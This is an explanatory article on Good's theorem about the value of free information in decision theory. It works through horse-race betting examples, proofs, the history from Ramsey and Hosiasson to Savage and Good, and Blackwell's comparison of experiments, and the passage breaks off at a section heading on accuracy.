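# Good's theorem on the value of information, and when updating on evidence is the best plan

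## What are acts, states, evidence and plans?

Good's theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It applies to agents that maximize expected utility, which means they score each act by averaging how good its possible results would be, weighted by probability, and take the act with the highest score. According to the theorem, such an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. It is named after the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, though the American statistician Leonard J. Savage had made the same point in a 1954 book.

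A closely related result is that, judged before the evidence arrives, no plan for responding to it is better than revising one's probabilities by a rule called conditionalization and then choosing an act with the highest expected utility. Both results rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook because ordinary decisions mostly satisfy them. When an assumption fails, the plan that looked best in advance may differ from what an agent would do after updating. Philosophers and economists disagree about which the agent should follow.

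### States, acts and payoffs

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage starts with a person who is uncertain about something, which he calls the world. A state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world. There are two states if the person wonders whether a single egg is rotten, and 2¹², or 4,096, if the person wonders which eggs in a dozen are rotten. Exactly one state is the true state. An event, or proposition, is a set of states. For example, the event that exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten contains 12 states.

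Savage explains acts with the example of making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. Only an act's consequence in each state matters to the choice, so Savage treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

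Savage requires states to be detailed enough to settle the consequence of every act. Suppose the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage then distinguishes four states, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Each act has a definite consequence in each of the four. States can be split in the same way until they cover everything relevant, including the evidence.

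Consequences can be anything that may happen to a person, so comparing them requires a common scale. Utility provides one by giving each consequence a number for how much the agent values it. An act and a state together then determine a payoff in utility. Savage justifies using these numbers by proving that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates chooses exactly as a maximizer of expected utility would. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, describe this representation theorem as the goal of his whole system. His probabilities are personal, meaning that they measure how confident a particular individual is, and he allows that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ.

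An agent's probabilities before it receives some evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. Decision theorists call a judgement *ex ante* if it relies on the prior alone. The prior expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states *s*, P(s) is the prior probability of a state, and u(a, s) is the payoff of the act in that state.

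Suppose an agent can bet on a horse or decline. The bet pays +1 if the horse wins and −1 if it loses, and declining pays 0 either way. The agent's prior probability of a win is 0.4, so betting has expected utility 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, and the agent declines. More generally, if *p* is the probability of a win, betting has expected utility 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half.

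Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Savage's formula assumes act-state independence, which means that the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act is being assessed. This assumption is harmless for a small bet on a horse race, because the bet doesn't affect how fast the horse runs. In other cases, an act may be a sign of the state or may influence it. The two main alternatives to the formula in those cases are evidential decision theory, which values an act by its expected utility conditional on performing it, and causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about.

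### Evidence and conditional probability

Before deciding, the agent can listen to a tipster, who will forecast either a win or a loss. This case is adapted from Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, where the horse is Red Rum and the stake is a dollar. The tip is free, and listening to it takes no time and means missing no other opportunity. The tipster need not be reliable, but the agent must have some opinion about how reliable the tipster is. Suppose the agent thinks that a forecast of a win has probability 0.4, and that the horse has a 0.7 chance of winning if the tipster forecasts a win and a 0.2 chance if the tipster forecasts a loss.

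The two forecasts form a partition, which is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true. Savage models every observation this way. Pettigrew separates this into two requirements. Evidence is factive if whatever the agent learns is true, and it is partitional if the propositions the agent might learn form a partition. Evidence can be factive without being partitional. For example, a ball may be red, blue or green, and an observer will learn either that it is not red or that it is not green. Both propositions are true if the ball is blue, so they do not form a partition, even if the observer never learns anything false.

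With the tip included, the two states of the race become four. The agent's opinions give each state a probability. For instance, a forecast of a win followed by a win has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

| | Horse wins | Horse loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipster forecasts a win | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Tipster forecasts a loss | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows that the probabilities are consistent. The probability of a win must equal the average of its probabilities after each forecast, weighted by how likely each forecast is, and 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. An agent with the same opinions about the tipster but a prior of 0.5 for a win would have inconsistent probabilities.

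The conditional probability of a proposition *h* given evidence *e* is

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e),

provided that P(e) is above zero. From the table, the probability of a win given a forecast of a win is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7, as it should be. It is easy to confuse this with the probability of a forecast of a win given that the horse wins. In this example the second figure is also 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7, but only because wins and forecasts of wins happen to be equally probable. In general the two differ.

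Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns *e*, its new probabilities should be its old probabilities conditional on *e*. The agent gives probability zero to the states that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor so that they sum to one. After a forecast of a win, the bottom two cells in the body of the table drop to zero, while 0.28 and 0.12 grow to 0.7 and 0.3, keeping their ratio of seven to three.

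Conditional probability is different from conditionalization, although Savage comes close to equating them when he interprets a conditional probability as the probability a person would assign after making the observation. The conditional probability of 0.7 is part of the agent's prior, so the agent has it before the tipster speaks and would have it even if he never spoke. Conditionalization adds a claim about how confident the agent should be in a win after the tipster speaks.

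### Plans

A plan, or policy, assigns an act to each piece of evidence the agent might receive. With two forecasts and two acts there are four plans. Each of them settles the agent's payoff in all four states:

| Plan | Forecast win, horse wins (0.28) | Forecast win, horse loses (0.12) | Forecast loss, horse wins (0.12) | Forecast loss, horse loses (0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the forecast | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
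| Bet only on a forecast of a win | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only on a forecast of a loss | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plan attaches a payoff to every state, so it is an act in Savage's sense, and the agent can compute its prior expected utility by the same formula. Savage calls such plans derived acts. The number of derived acts grows quickly with the number of possible observations. In his example, a shopper can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes after an observation with five possible outcomes. These four basic acts yield 4⁵, or 1,024, derived acts.

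Savage's theory handles decisions that unfold over time by treating what people ordinarily regard as a chain of decisions as the choice of one plan at the start. He associates this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap." He writes that choosing a single plan for one's whole life would be ridiculous, and that even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan in full. The method works for "small worlds", limited situations that someone has isolated from the larger world, and he knew of no general rule for deciding what a small world should include.

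Some authors also speak of plans for belief. Pettigrew's "updating plan" assigns a new set of probabilities to each piece of evidence, whereas a plan in Savage's sense assigns an act. An updating plan and a rule for choosing acts together yield a plan for acting, but different updating plans can yield the same plan for acting. For example, an agent that conditionalizes on a forecast of a win and raises its probability of a win to 0.7 places the bet, and so does an agent that overreacts and raises it to 0.9.

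### Three questions about a free tip

The example of the horse and the tipster raises three questions that discussions of Good's theorem often conflate. The first is whether the agent should listen to the tip. The second is which of the four plans is best according to the agent's prior. The third is how confident the agent should be, after hearing the forecast, that the horse will win.

Whether the agent should listen to the forecast depends on what it will then do, which may differ from what the best plan prescribes. Pettigrew notes that we can value gathering evidence only after fixing how the agent will respond to it. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that Good's proof makes a strong assumption about this response, namely that the agent is certain it will conditionalize and then maximize expected utility. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to plant a worm in his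 brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. If this prisoner were at the racetrack, he could foresee that he would bet only if the forecast were a loss. By the prior, betting that way is worth 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.36, whereas without the forecast he would decline the bet and get 0. He therefore has good reason not to listen, although his table of plans is the same as anyone else's.

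Testing something can also change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. No plan for using the result helps in this case, because the test uses up the match.

One difference between the question about belief and the question about plans is the standard of success. Someone who hears the forecast but has no money to bet still has to decide how confident to be that the horse will win. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) lists arguments for conditionalizing, including one based on the decisions that posterior probabilities lead to and another based on how good those probabilities are epistemically, whatever the agent does with them.

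An agent can also have a plan now, but it will only have its posterior later. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, observes that getting from one to the other requires a further norm, that agents should follow through on their plans. According to Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, two of the most influential arguments for conditionalization are about plans. Without the further norm, an argument of this kind shows what an agent should intend before the evidence comes in, but not what it should believe afterwards.

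Horowitz gives a case in which the plan with the best results seems to differ from the rational response to the evidence. You learn that she has bought a salamander, either a red one or a spotted one, and that she likes them equally. It seems reasonable to be 50 percent confident in each. But she also likes you to be right, and is uncannily good at matching her choice to your belief. If you believe the salamander is red, she picks the red one, and if you stay neutral, she tosses a coin. A plan to become certain that it is red would therefore give you a perfectly accurate belief, while a plan to stay at 50 percent would not. Horowitz still takes certainty to be irrational, and concludes that we shouldn't work out what to believe by judging plans by their results when carried out. One could instead hold that you should have the accurate belief. The case is awkward because the salamander's color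 depends on the plan, which is never true of the horse.

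## Why is free information never expected to hurt?

Good's theorem applies to an agent that can make a free observation before choosing an act. It assumes act-state independence, factive and partitional evidence, and an observation that changes neither the states nor the payoffs. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize and then maximize expected utility. Under these conditions, observing before choosing has at least as high a prior expected utility as choosing at once. The value of information is the difference between the two, so it is never negative.

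### The proof line by line

Let *e* be a piece of evidence the agent might receive. States are detailed enough to settle which evidence arrives, so each state belongs to exactly one *e*. For each act *a* and each *e*, let

g(a, e) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states in *e*. This is the part of the act's expected utility that comes from *e*. The parts add up to the whole, so EU(a) = Σₑ g(a, e). An agent that chooses at once takes the act with the highest total, and expects

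maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

Now suppose the agent observes first and learns *e*. Once it has conditionalized, the expected utility of an act is g(a, e) / P(e), and the agent takes the act for which this is highest. To work out beforehand what this is worth, the agent weights each result by the probability of learning *e* and adds up:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ [g(a, e) / P(e)] = Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

The two occurrences of P(e) cancel, because dividing every act's score by the same positive number doesn't change which act comes out on top.

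So choosing at once is worth the maximum of some sums, and observing first is worth the sum of some maxima. To see that the sum of the maxima is at least as large, let *a\** be the act the agent would choose at once. For each *e*, maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ g(a\*, e), since *a\** is one of the acts available after *e*. Adding these inequalities over all *e* gives

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ Σₑ g(a\*, e) = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e),

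which completes the proof. An agent that chooses at once has to use the same act for every *e*, while an agent that waits can pick the best act for each.

In the example of the horse and the tipster, betting after a forecast of a win contributes 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16, and betting after a forecast of a loss contributes 0.12 − 0.48 = −0.36.

| | Forecast of a win | Forecast of a loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
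| Bet | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The agent declines and gets 0 without the tip but expects 0.16 with it, so the tip is worth 0.16. If listening lowered the agent's utility, the agent should still listen as long as the loss was less than 0.16.

Perfect information would be worth more. An agent that could learn the result of the race in advance would bet exactly when the horse was going to win, which has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. No tip about this race could be worth more, which follows from a generalization that Pettigrew sets out. If one partition divides the states at least as finely as another, learning the true member of the finer partition is worth at least as much. The proof applies the same argument separately within each member of the coarser partition. Making no observation amounts to learning the true member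 of a partition with only one member, so Good's theorem is a special case.

### When is information worth something?

The value of information is positive exactly when the agent might learn something that makes its original choice no longer one of the best. If *a\** is still a best act after every *e* that has positive probability, then each inequality in the proof is an equality and the observation has zero value. If *a\** is not a best act after some such *e*, the agent expects to gain by switching, and it expects no loss after any other *e*, so the total value is positive.

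A tip may therefore be relevant to the race and still have no practical value. Suppose a forecast of a win would raise the probability of a win only from 0.4 to 0.45. The agent would decline the bet whatever it heard. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the gain as strict unless the set of best acts is the same after every outcome. This condition counts slightly too many cases as strict gains. If the two forecasts are equally likely and lead to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, then betting and declining tie after a forecast of a win, while declining is the only best act after a forecast of a loss. The sets differ, but declining is a best act in both cases, so the tip is worth 0.

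### Why can a true tip still do harm?

Good's theorem is about expected value, so free information can still hurt in a particular case. Suppose an agent bets only when a forecast predicts a win. It has a 0.28 chance of winning a bet that it would otherwise have declined, and a 0.12 chance of losing one. In the remaining 0.60 of cases, the forecast makes no difference. The forecast is worth 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16 on average, even though it leaves the agent worse off 12% of the time.

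Learning something true can leave an agent worse off even if it responds correctly. In Pettigrew's example, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. Going out has a utility of 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, which averages 7, so you would stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so you go, and if it is windy you get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea. If it is raining you stay in and get 8, and otherwise you go out and expect 10, so the prior expected utility of finding out is (1/3) × 8 + (2/3) × 10, or about 9.3. The possible gain of 6 on a sunny day outweighs the equally likely loss of 2 on a windy one.

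The expected value in Good's theorem is also calculated from the agent's own opinions. Suppose an onlooker agrees that the horse has a 0.4 chance of winning and that the tipster has a 0.4 chance of forecasting a win, but thinks the tipster is guessing. The onlooker expects the tip to lead the agent to take a bet worth −0.2 on 40 percent of occasions, which gives the tip an expected value of −0.08. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the theorem concerns what the agent expects given its own opinion of the tipster, and that opinion may be mistaken.

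Pettigrew also derives the theorem from Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer one option to another on learning that a proposition is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should prefer it before you know which. If the agent hears a forecast of a win, it will think that betting is better than declining, and without the tip it would have declined. If it hears a forecast of a loss, it will decline, as it would have done anyway. In both cases it will approve of having listened, and it could regret listening only after the race, so by the sure-thing principle it should want to listen now.

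### A second proof, from convexity

A different proof starts with V(*p*), the expected utility of the agent's best act when the horse has probability *p* of winning. Betting is worth 2*p* − 1 and declining is worth 0, so V(*p*) = max(0, 2*p* − 1). The graph is flat at 0 until *p* reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1.

A function is convex if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. V is convex in every decision problem, not only this one. To see why, mix two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The expected utility of any act at the mixture is the same mixture of its expected utilities at *p* and at *q*, and those can't exceed V(p) and V(q). This is true of the act that is best at the mixture in particular, so

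V(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q).

The other ingredient is that the prior is always the weighted average of the possible posteriors, as it was for the horse. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Applied to V, it yields

Σₑ P(e) × V(posterior after e) ≥ V(prior).

The left side is the expected utility of observing first, and the right side is that of choosing at once.

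On the graph of V, the value of a tip is the gap at the prior between the curve and the line joining the points for the two posteriors. Posteriors of 0.2 and 0.7 give the points (0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.4). At the prior of 0.4, the line joining them has a height of 0.16 and V is 0, so the tip is worth 0.16. With perfect information, the posteriors are 0 and 1, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a height of 0.4 at the prior, so the information is worth 0.4. If both posteriors are below 0.5, the line lies along the flat part of the graph and the tip is worth nothing.

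In *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, De Lara (2026) proves the result this way, representing information as a distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior. The argument does not depend on what the agent observed to arrive at the posteriors. Skyrms uses this to extend the theorem to agents that cannot state exactly what they have learned.

### Who proved it first?

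The theorem answers a puzzle that is older than any of its proofs. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer discussed the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On this view, the probability that a horse will win given only its jockey's name and the probability given everything known about the race are different figures, and both are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the figure that uses more evidence. Torsell recounts that C. D. Broad had raised a similar difficulty in 1914 and that John Maynard Keynes had called the question "highly perplexing" in 1921.

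In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, worked out an answer in a two-page note called "Weight or the Value of Knowledge". He died in January 1930 without publishing it. Skyrms found it in 1986, and it appeared in print in 1990. Ramsey's agent sets the value of one or more continuous variables, such as the size of a stake, rather than picking from a short list of acts. Assuming that expected utility varies smoothly with these variables, Ramsey argued that V curves upward everywhere, with no straight stretches. Any evidence that changes the probability of the relevant proposition, however slightly, therefore has positive value.

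Suppose the agent has to name a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of the number's distance from 1 if the horse wins, or from 0 if the horse loses. The best number to name is *p*, so V(p) = −*p*(1 − *p*). At the prior of 0.4 this is −0.24. With the tip, the agent expects 0.4 × (−0.21) + 0.6 × (−0.16) = −0.18, so the tip is worth 0.06. Even a tip that moved the probability only to 0.39 or 0.41 would be worth a little, because the agent would adjust its number. That weaker tip would be worthless to an agent that could only bet or decline.

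The first published proof was by Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge. In "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?", published in *Mind* in 1931, she imagined a playing card lying face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13 if we know only that someone drew it from a full pack, but 1/5 if we also know that its back has a mark and that one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. She asked why we are more satisfied with the second figure. In a case like this, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class of cases for which one has evidence also favours the second figure. Schurz (2025) observes in *The requirement of total evidence* that, when the hypothesis is a prediction about a single individual, this advice coincides with the demand to use all one's evidence.

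Hosiasson answers by comparing two people who face the same long series of bets. One knows only a general description of each case, and the other also knows a detail about it. Torsell illustrates this with coins from a bag. Red coins land heads with a chance of 0.8 and blue coins with a chance of 0.3. The average over the bag is 0.5, so 40 percent of the coins are red. Suppose both people must stake 1 on heads or tails in each of 100 flips, and the results match the chances exactly. Then 32 of the 40 red flips and 18 of the 60 blue flips land heads, for a total of 50. Someone who can't see the colors and always calls heads breaks even. Someone who can see them calls heads on red and tails on blue, and gains 24 on each color, or 48 in all.

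This version of the argument shows that the better-informed person will actually gain at least as much, but only if frequencies match probabilities. Hosiasson didn't think they had to match, so she gave a further argument about the sum of expected gains. There she still assumed that each description applies as often as its probability implies, although Torsell finds that the inequality doesn't need this assumption. Pettigrew credits her with the general theorem about finer and coarser partitions. On Torsell's reconstruction, however, she proved a result about one highly structured problem of repeated betting, though the mathematical step is the same and she suggested that the result could be extended.

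Savage proved the theorem independently in chapter 7 of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good acknowledged two later works as influences: Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which discusses the value of sampling information, and a 1965 textbook by Dennis Lindley, which states part of the proof. Good's three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), proves the theorem for any finite set of acts and hypotheses. Good's main claim for the proof was that it connects Ayer's puzzle with the principle of maximizing expected utility. He remarked that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science, Ayer and those who discussed his paper, had overlooked the connection.

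One objection is that Good answered a different question. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence tells people to use all the evidence they already have, while Good's theorem is about whether to acquire more. Good replied that the evidence one already has is like a written record, and that consulting the record is an observation. If consulting it is free, the theorem applies. This reply works for evidence that an agent has yet to take into account, but the reason it gives for using that evidence is practical. Hosiasson had conceded in 1931 that her answer was epistemological only from a pragmatic point of view. Pettigrew describes a purely epistemic counterpart, due to Graham Oddie in 1997, in which the accuracy of the agent's probabilities replaces the payoff from acting.

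### When is one observation better than another for everyone?

Good's theorem compares making an observation with making none. To compare two observations, it helps to describe each one separately from the agent's prior beliefs. Statisticians call an observation an experiment and describe it by the probability of each possible signal in each state. In the example, the tipster forecasts a win in 70 percent of the races the horse wins and in 20 percent of those it loses.

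The value of an experiment depends on the agent's prior, the available acts and their payoffs. With the same tipster and the same bet, an agent whose prior for a win is 0.5 would value the tip at 0.25. An agent whose prior is below 2/9 will decline the bet whatever the tipster forecasts, and one whose prior is above 8/11 will bet regardless, so the tip is worth nothing to either. Even so, some experiments are better than others for every agent in every decision problem, and the statistician David Blackwell's theorem identifies them.

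Suppose a friend passes on the tipster's forecast but reverses it one time in ten, at random. The friend then reports a forecast of a win in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of the races that the horse wins, and in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 percent of those that it loses. The friend's report is a garbling of the tip, meaning that someone could produce it from the tip by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the race. In general, an experiment with signals *y′* is a garbling of one with signals *y* if

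P(y′ | s) = Σ g(y′ | y) × P(y | s) for every state *s*,

where the sum runs over the signals *y*. The number g(y′ | y) is the probability of replacing signal *y* with *y′*, and it must not depend on the state.

Blackwell's theorem states that experiment A is at least as valuable as experiment B to every expected-utility maximizer, whatever its prior, acts and payoffs, if and only if B is a garbling of A. The "if" direction is easy to show. An agent with the original tip could add the noise itself and then act as it would have on the friend's report, so it can't do worse with the tip than with the report.

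For the other direction, suppose experiment B is not a garbling of experiment A. The garblings of A form a closed convex set, and B lies outside it, so a plane separates B from the set. The coefficients of that plane can serve as the payoffs of a decision problem with one act for each signal of B. In this problem, an agent that observes B and takes the act corresponding to its signal gets a higher expected utility than it could get by observing A, however it responded to A.

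In many pairs of experiments, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose a cautious tipster forecasts a win in only half of the races the horse wins, but never when it loses. Adding noise to the original tip can't produce win forecasts that are always right, and adding noise to the cautious tip can't produce the original one. The table gives the expected utility of choosing after each tip, with a prior of 0.4, for the original bet and a bet at longer odds.

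| | Bet pays +1 or −1 | Bet pays +3 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | 0 | 0.60 |
| Original tip | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Friend's report of the original tip | 0.108 | 0.636 |
| Cautious tip | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Perfect information | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The friend's report is worse than the original tip in both columns, as it must be. The cautious tip is better than the original for the even bet, where the main danger is backing a loser. At the longer odds, the agent would bet even without a tip, so a tip is useful only if it could lead the agent to decline. When the cautious tipster forecasts a loss, the probability of a win falls only to 0.25, where betting and declining are equally good, so the cautious tip is worth nothing at those odds.

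Equivalently, a more informative experiment spreads the posteriors further from the prior without changing their average. The original tip leads to 0.7 or 0.2, and the friend's report leads to about 0.63 or 0.23, both closer to the prior of 0.4. The cautious tip leads to 1 or 0.25, which is further from the prior than the original on one side and closer on the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* lists another equivalent criterion, which Morris DeGroot published in 1962. Under this criterion, the better experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much on every concave measure of uncertainty.

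Several people helped establish Blackwell's theorem. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) gave a method for comparing two experiments. Sherman and Stein then showed that it agrees with an earlier method by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman if the number of possible outcomes is finite. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof that removes this restriction. Observing nothing is a garbling of every experiment, since anyone can replace a signal with a constant. Good's theorem therefore follows from the easy direction of Blackwell's.

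### Which decisions gain more from all information?

Blackwell asked which experiments are better in every decision problem. Economists have recently asked the reverse question of when every experiment is more valuable in one decision problem than in another. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that this happens if and only if V for the first problem minus V for the second is convex.

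Whitmeyer shows that having more options can make information less valuable, even though there are more ways to use it. In one example, a doctor is treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only put the hand in a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced, makes information at least as valuable as before. Adding gentle exercises, which are a reasonable compromise when the doctor is unsure, can make it less valuable. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, evidence that slightly shifts the doctor's opinion helps in choosing between a cast and nothing. But if exercises are also available, the doctor prescribes them whatever the evidence shows, so the evidence is worthless.

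The difference is that surgery replaces only one of the existing treatments, while the exercises replace each of them for some range of opinions. Whitmeyer calls a new option refining if it is best at some probabilities and replaces only one existing option. Adding one undominated option makes all information more valuable if and only if the option is refining. Removing options can't have this effect unless the removal makes no difference or eliminates every option that was uniquely best at some probabilities.

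The racetrack example has an equivalent of both treatments. Suppose the bookmaker adds a small bet that pays +0.5 if the horse wins and −0.3 if it loses. This bet is the best option when *p* is between 0.375 and about 0.58, so it replaces declining at some values of *p* and the original bet at others. Without a tip, the agent with a prior of 0.4 would now place the small bet and expect 0.02. With the tip it would still expect 0.16, so the tip is worth only 0.14. Suppose instead that the bookmaker adds a large bet that pays +1.5 if the horse wins and −3 if it loses. This bet is best only when *p* is above 0.8, where the agent would otherwise have placed the original bet, so it is refining. The original tip is still worth 0.16, because it never makes the agent that confident, but the value of the cautious tip rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

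De Lara gives a condition on the decision problems themselves. Every piece of information is worth at least as much in one problem as in another if and only if the first problem is equivalent to facing the second together with an additional, independent decision and receiving the sum of the two payoffs. The proof uses the convexity of the difference between the two V functions. Technicalities aside, every convex function of the probabilities is the maximum of a collection of linear functions. Each linear function corresponds to an act, so the difference is itself the V function of a decision problem, which serves as the additional decision.

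*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) gives the example of a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant. A diner who chooses both a starter and a dessert values any information about the restaurant at least as much as one who chooses only a starter. A diner who must choose between having a starter and having a dessert may value it more or less than the starter-only diner does. Whitmeyer's refining options fit this condition even though they look like alternatives rather than additions. For example, offering the large bet as an alternative to the original bet is equivalent to adding a separate side bet that pays +0.5 or −2. The agent takes the side bet only when *p* is above 0.8, when it also places the original bet, and the two together pay +1.5 or −3.

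## Why does the prior recommend a plan of conditionalizing?

Good's theorem compares observing with choosing at once, and assumes that the agent will conditionalize on whatever it observes. If the tipster shouts his forecast, the agent will hear it whether it wants to or not, but it can still ask which of its four plans for responding to the forecast is best. A separate result shows that, judged by the prior, no plan is better than conditionalizing on the forecast and then choosing an act with the highest expected utility.

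The prior can recommend a plan of conditionalizing even where the conclusion of Good's theorem is false. It is false of Skyrms's prisoner, who will conditionalize on the opposite of what he observes. By his prior, the best of the four plans is still to bet only if the forecast is a win, but he won't carry out that plan.

### One term for each piece of evidence

Let *f* be a plan, so that f(e) is the act it assigns to evidence *e*. In a state *s* that belongs to *e*, the agent learns *e*, performs f(e) and gets u(f(e), s). The prior expected utility of the plan is therefore

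EU(f) = Σₑ Σ P(s) × u(f(e), s) = Σₑ g(f(e), e),

where the inner sum runs over the states in *e*. As in the proof of Good's theorem, g(a, e) is the part of an act's expected utility that comes from *e*.

Each term on the right contains only one of the plan's acts. If the agent changes what it will do after a forecast of a loss, only the term for that forecast changes. The agent can therefore maximize the sum by choosing, for each piece of evidence, the act that maximizes the corresponding term.

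Maximizing a term is the same as maximizing expected utility with the conditional probabilities. Since P(s) = P(e) × P(s | e) for every state in *e*,

g(a, e) = P(e) × Σ P(s | e) × u(a, s).

The factor P(e) is the same for every act, so if it is above zero, the act with the largest g(a, e) is also the act with the highest expected utility conditional on *e*. An agent that conditionalizes and then maximizes will choose that act. Here are the terms for the four plans at the racetrack, with the best plan first:

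| Plan | Term for a forecast of a win | Term for a forecast of a loss | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet only on a forecast of a win | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet whatever the forecast | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Bet only on a forecast of a loss | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

An agent that conditionalizes has a probability of 0.7 for a win after the first forecast and 0.2 after the second, so it bets after the first and declines after the second, which is the top plan. The two plans that ignore the forecast are worth the same as betting and declining without a forecast. Good's theorem follows because the best plan overall can't be worse than the best plan that ignores the evidence.

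Because the terms are separate, the agent has much less to work out. Savage's shopper has 1,024 plans for buying grapes, but can wait for the observation and compare only four quantities. The shopper will then choose what the best of the 1,024 plans prescribes for that observation.

If P(e) is zero, the term for *e* is zero whatever the agent would do, so the prior does not determine how to respond to evidence the agent was certain it would not receive. The result is also about the value of plans before the evidence arrives, and it does not settle whether the agent should still follow the best plan afterwards.

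### Why do other posteriors do worse?

Nothing so far shows that the agent has to conditionalize. An agent that overreacts to a forecast of a win, moving to a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, also follows the best plan. We need a different bet to tell the two agents apart.

Suppose that after learning *e* an agent would give some proposition *h* the probability *q*, when its prior conditional probability P(h | e) is a different number, *p*. Take a ticket that pays 1 if *h* is true and nothing otherwise, and set its price *r* somewhere between *p* and *q*. If *q* is the larger number, the agent will buy the ticket after learning *e*, because it thinks the ticket is worth more than *r*. Judged by the prior, this purchase contributes

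P(e) × (p − r)

to the expected utility of its plan, which is negative, while declining would contribute 0. If *q* is the smaller number, let the agent sell the ticket at *r* instead. It will do so, and the contribution is P(e) × (r − p), which is negative again. An agent that conditionalizes would turn down both offers.

For the agent that overreacts, a ticket on the horse at a price of 0.8 leads to a loss in expectation, by the prior. After a forecast of a win, the agent buys the ticket, expecting to gain 0.1. But the prior gives a 0.28 chance that it buys and gains 0.2, and a 0.12 chance that it buys and loses 0.8, for an expected loss of 0.04. The same method works for an agent that still gives some probability to what the evidence excludes, since *h* can be the proposition that *e* is false, for which *p* is zero.

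In *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew gives a theorem about updating plans that assign a single posterior to each piece of evidence. A plan to conditionalize has at least as high a prior expected utility as any other such plan in every decision problem, and a strictly higher one in some. He credits the theorem to Savage, to Good, and to Brown's *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* (1976).

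The words "in some" leave room for an objection. If the agent knows that nobody will offer it a ticket priced between 0.7 and 0.9, overreacting costs it nothing, and the theorem gives it no reason to stop. But agents seldom know exactly which choices they will face. Suppose the price of the ticket is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the agent buys whenever the price is below its posterior *q*. Its expected gain, calculated with the conditional probability *p*, is *pq* − *q*²/2. This is highest when *q* = *p*, and any other posterior costs the agent (*q* − *p*)²/2. Overreacting to a forecast of a win has an expected cost of 0.02. An agent that is unsure about the price can avoid this small loss only by conditionalizing.

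### Accuracy and sure losses

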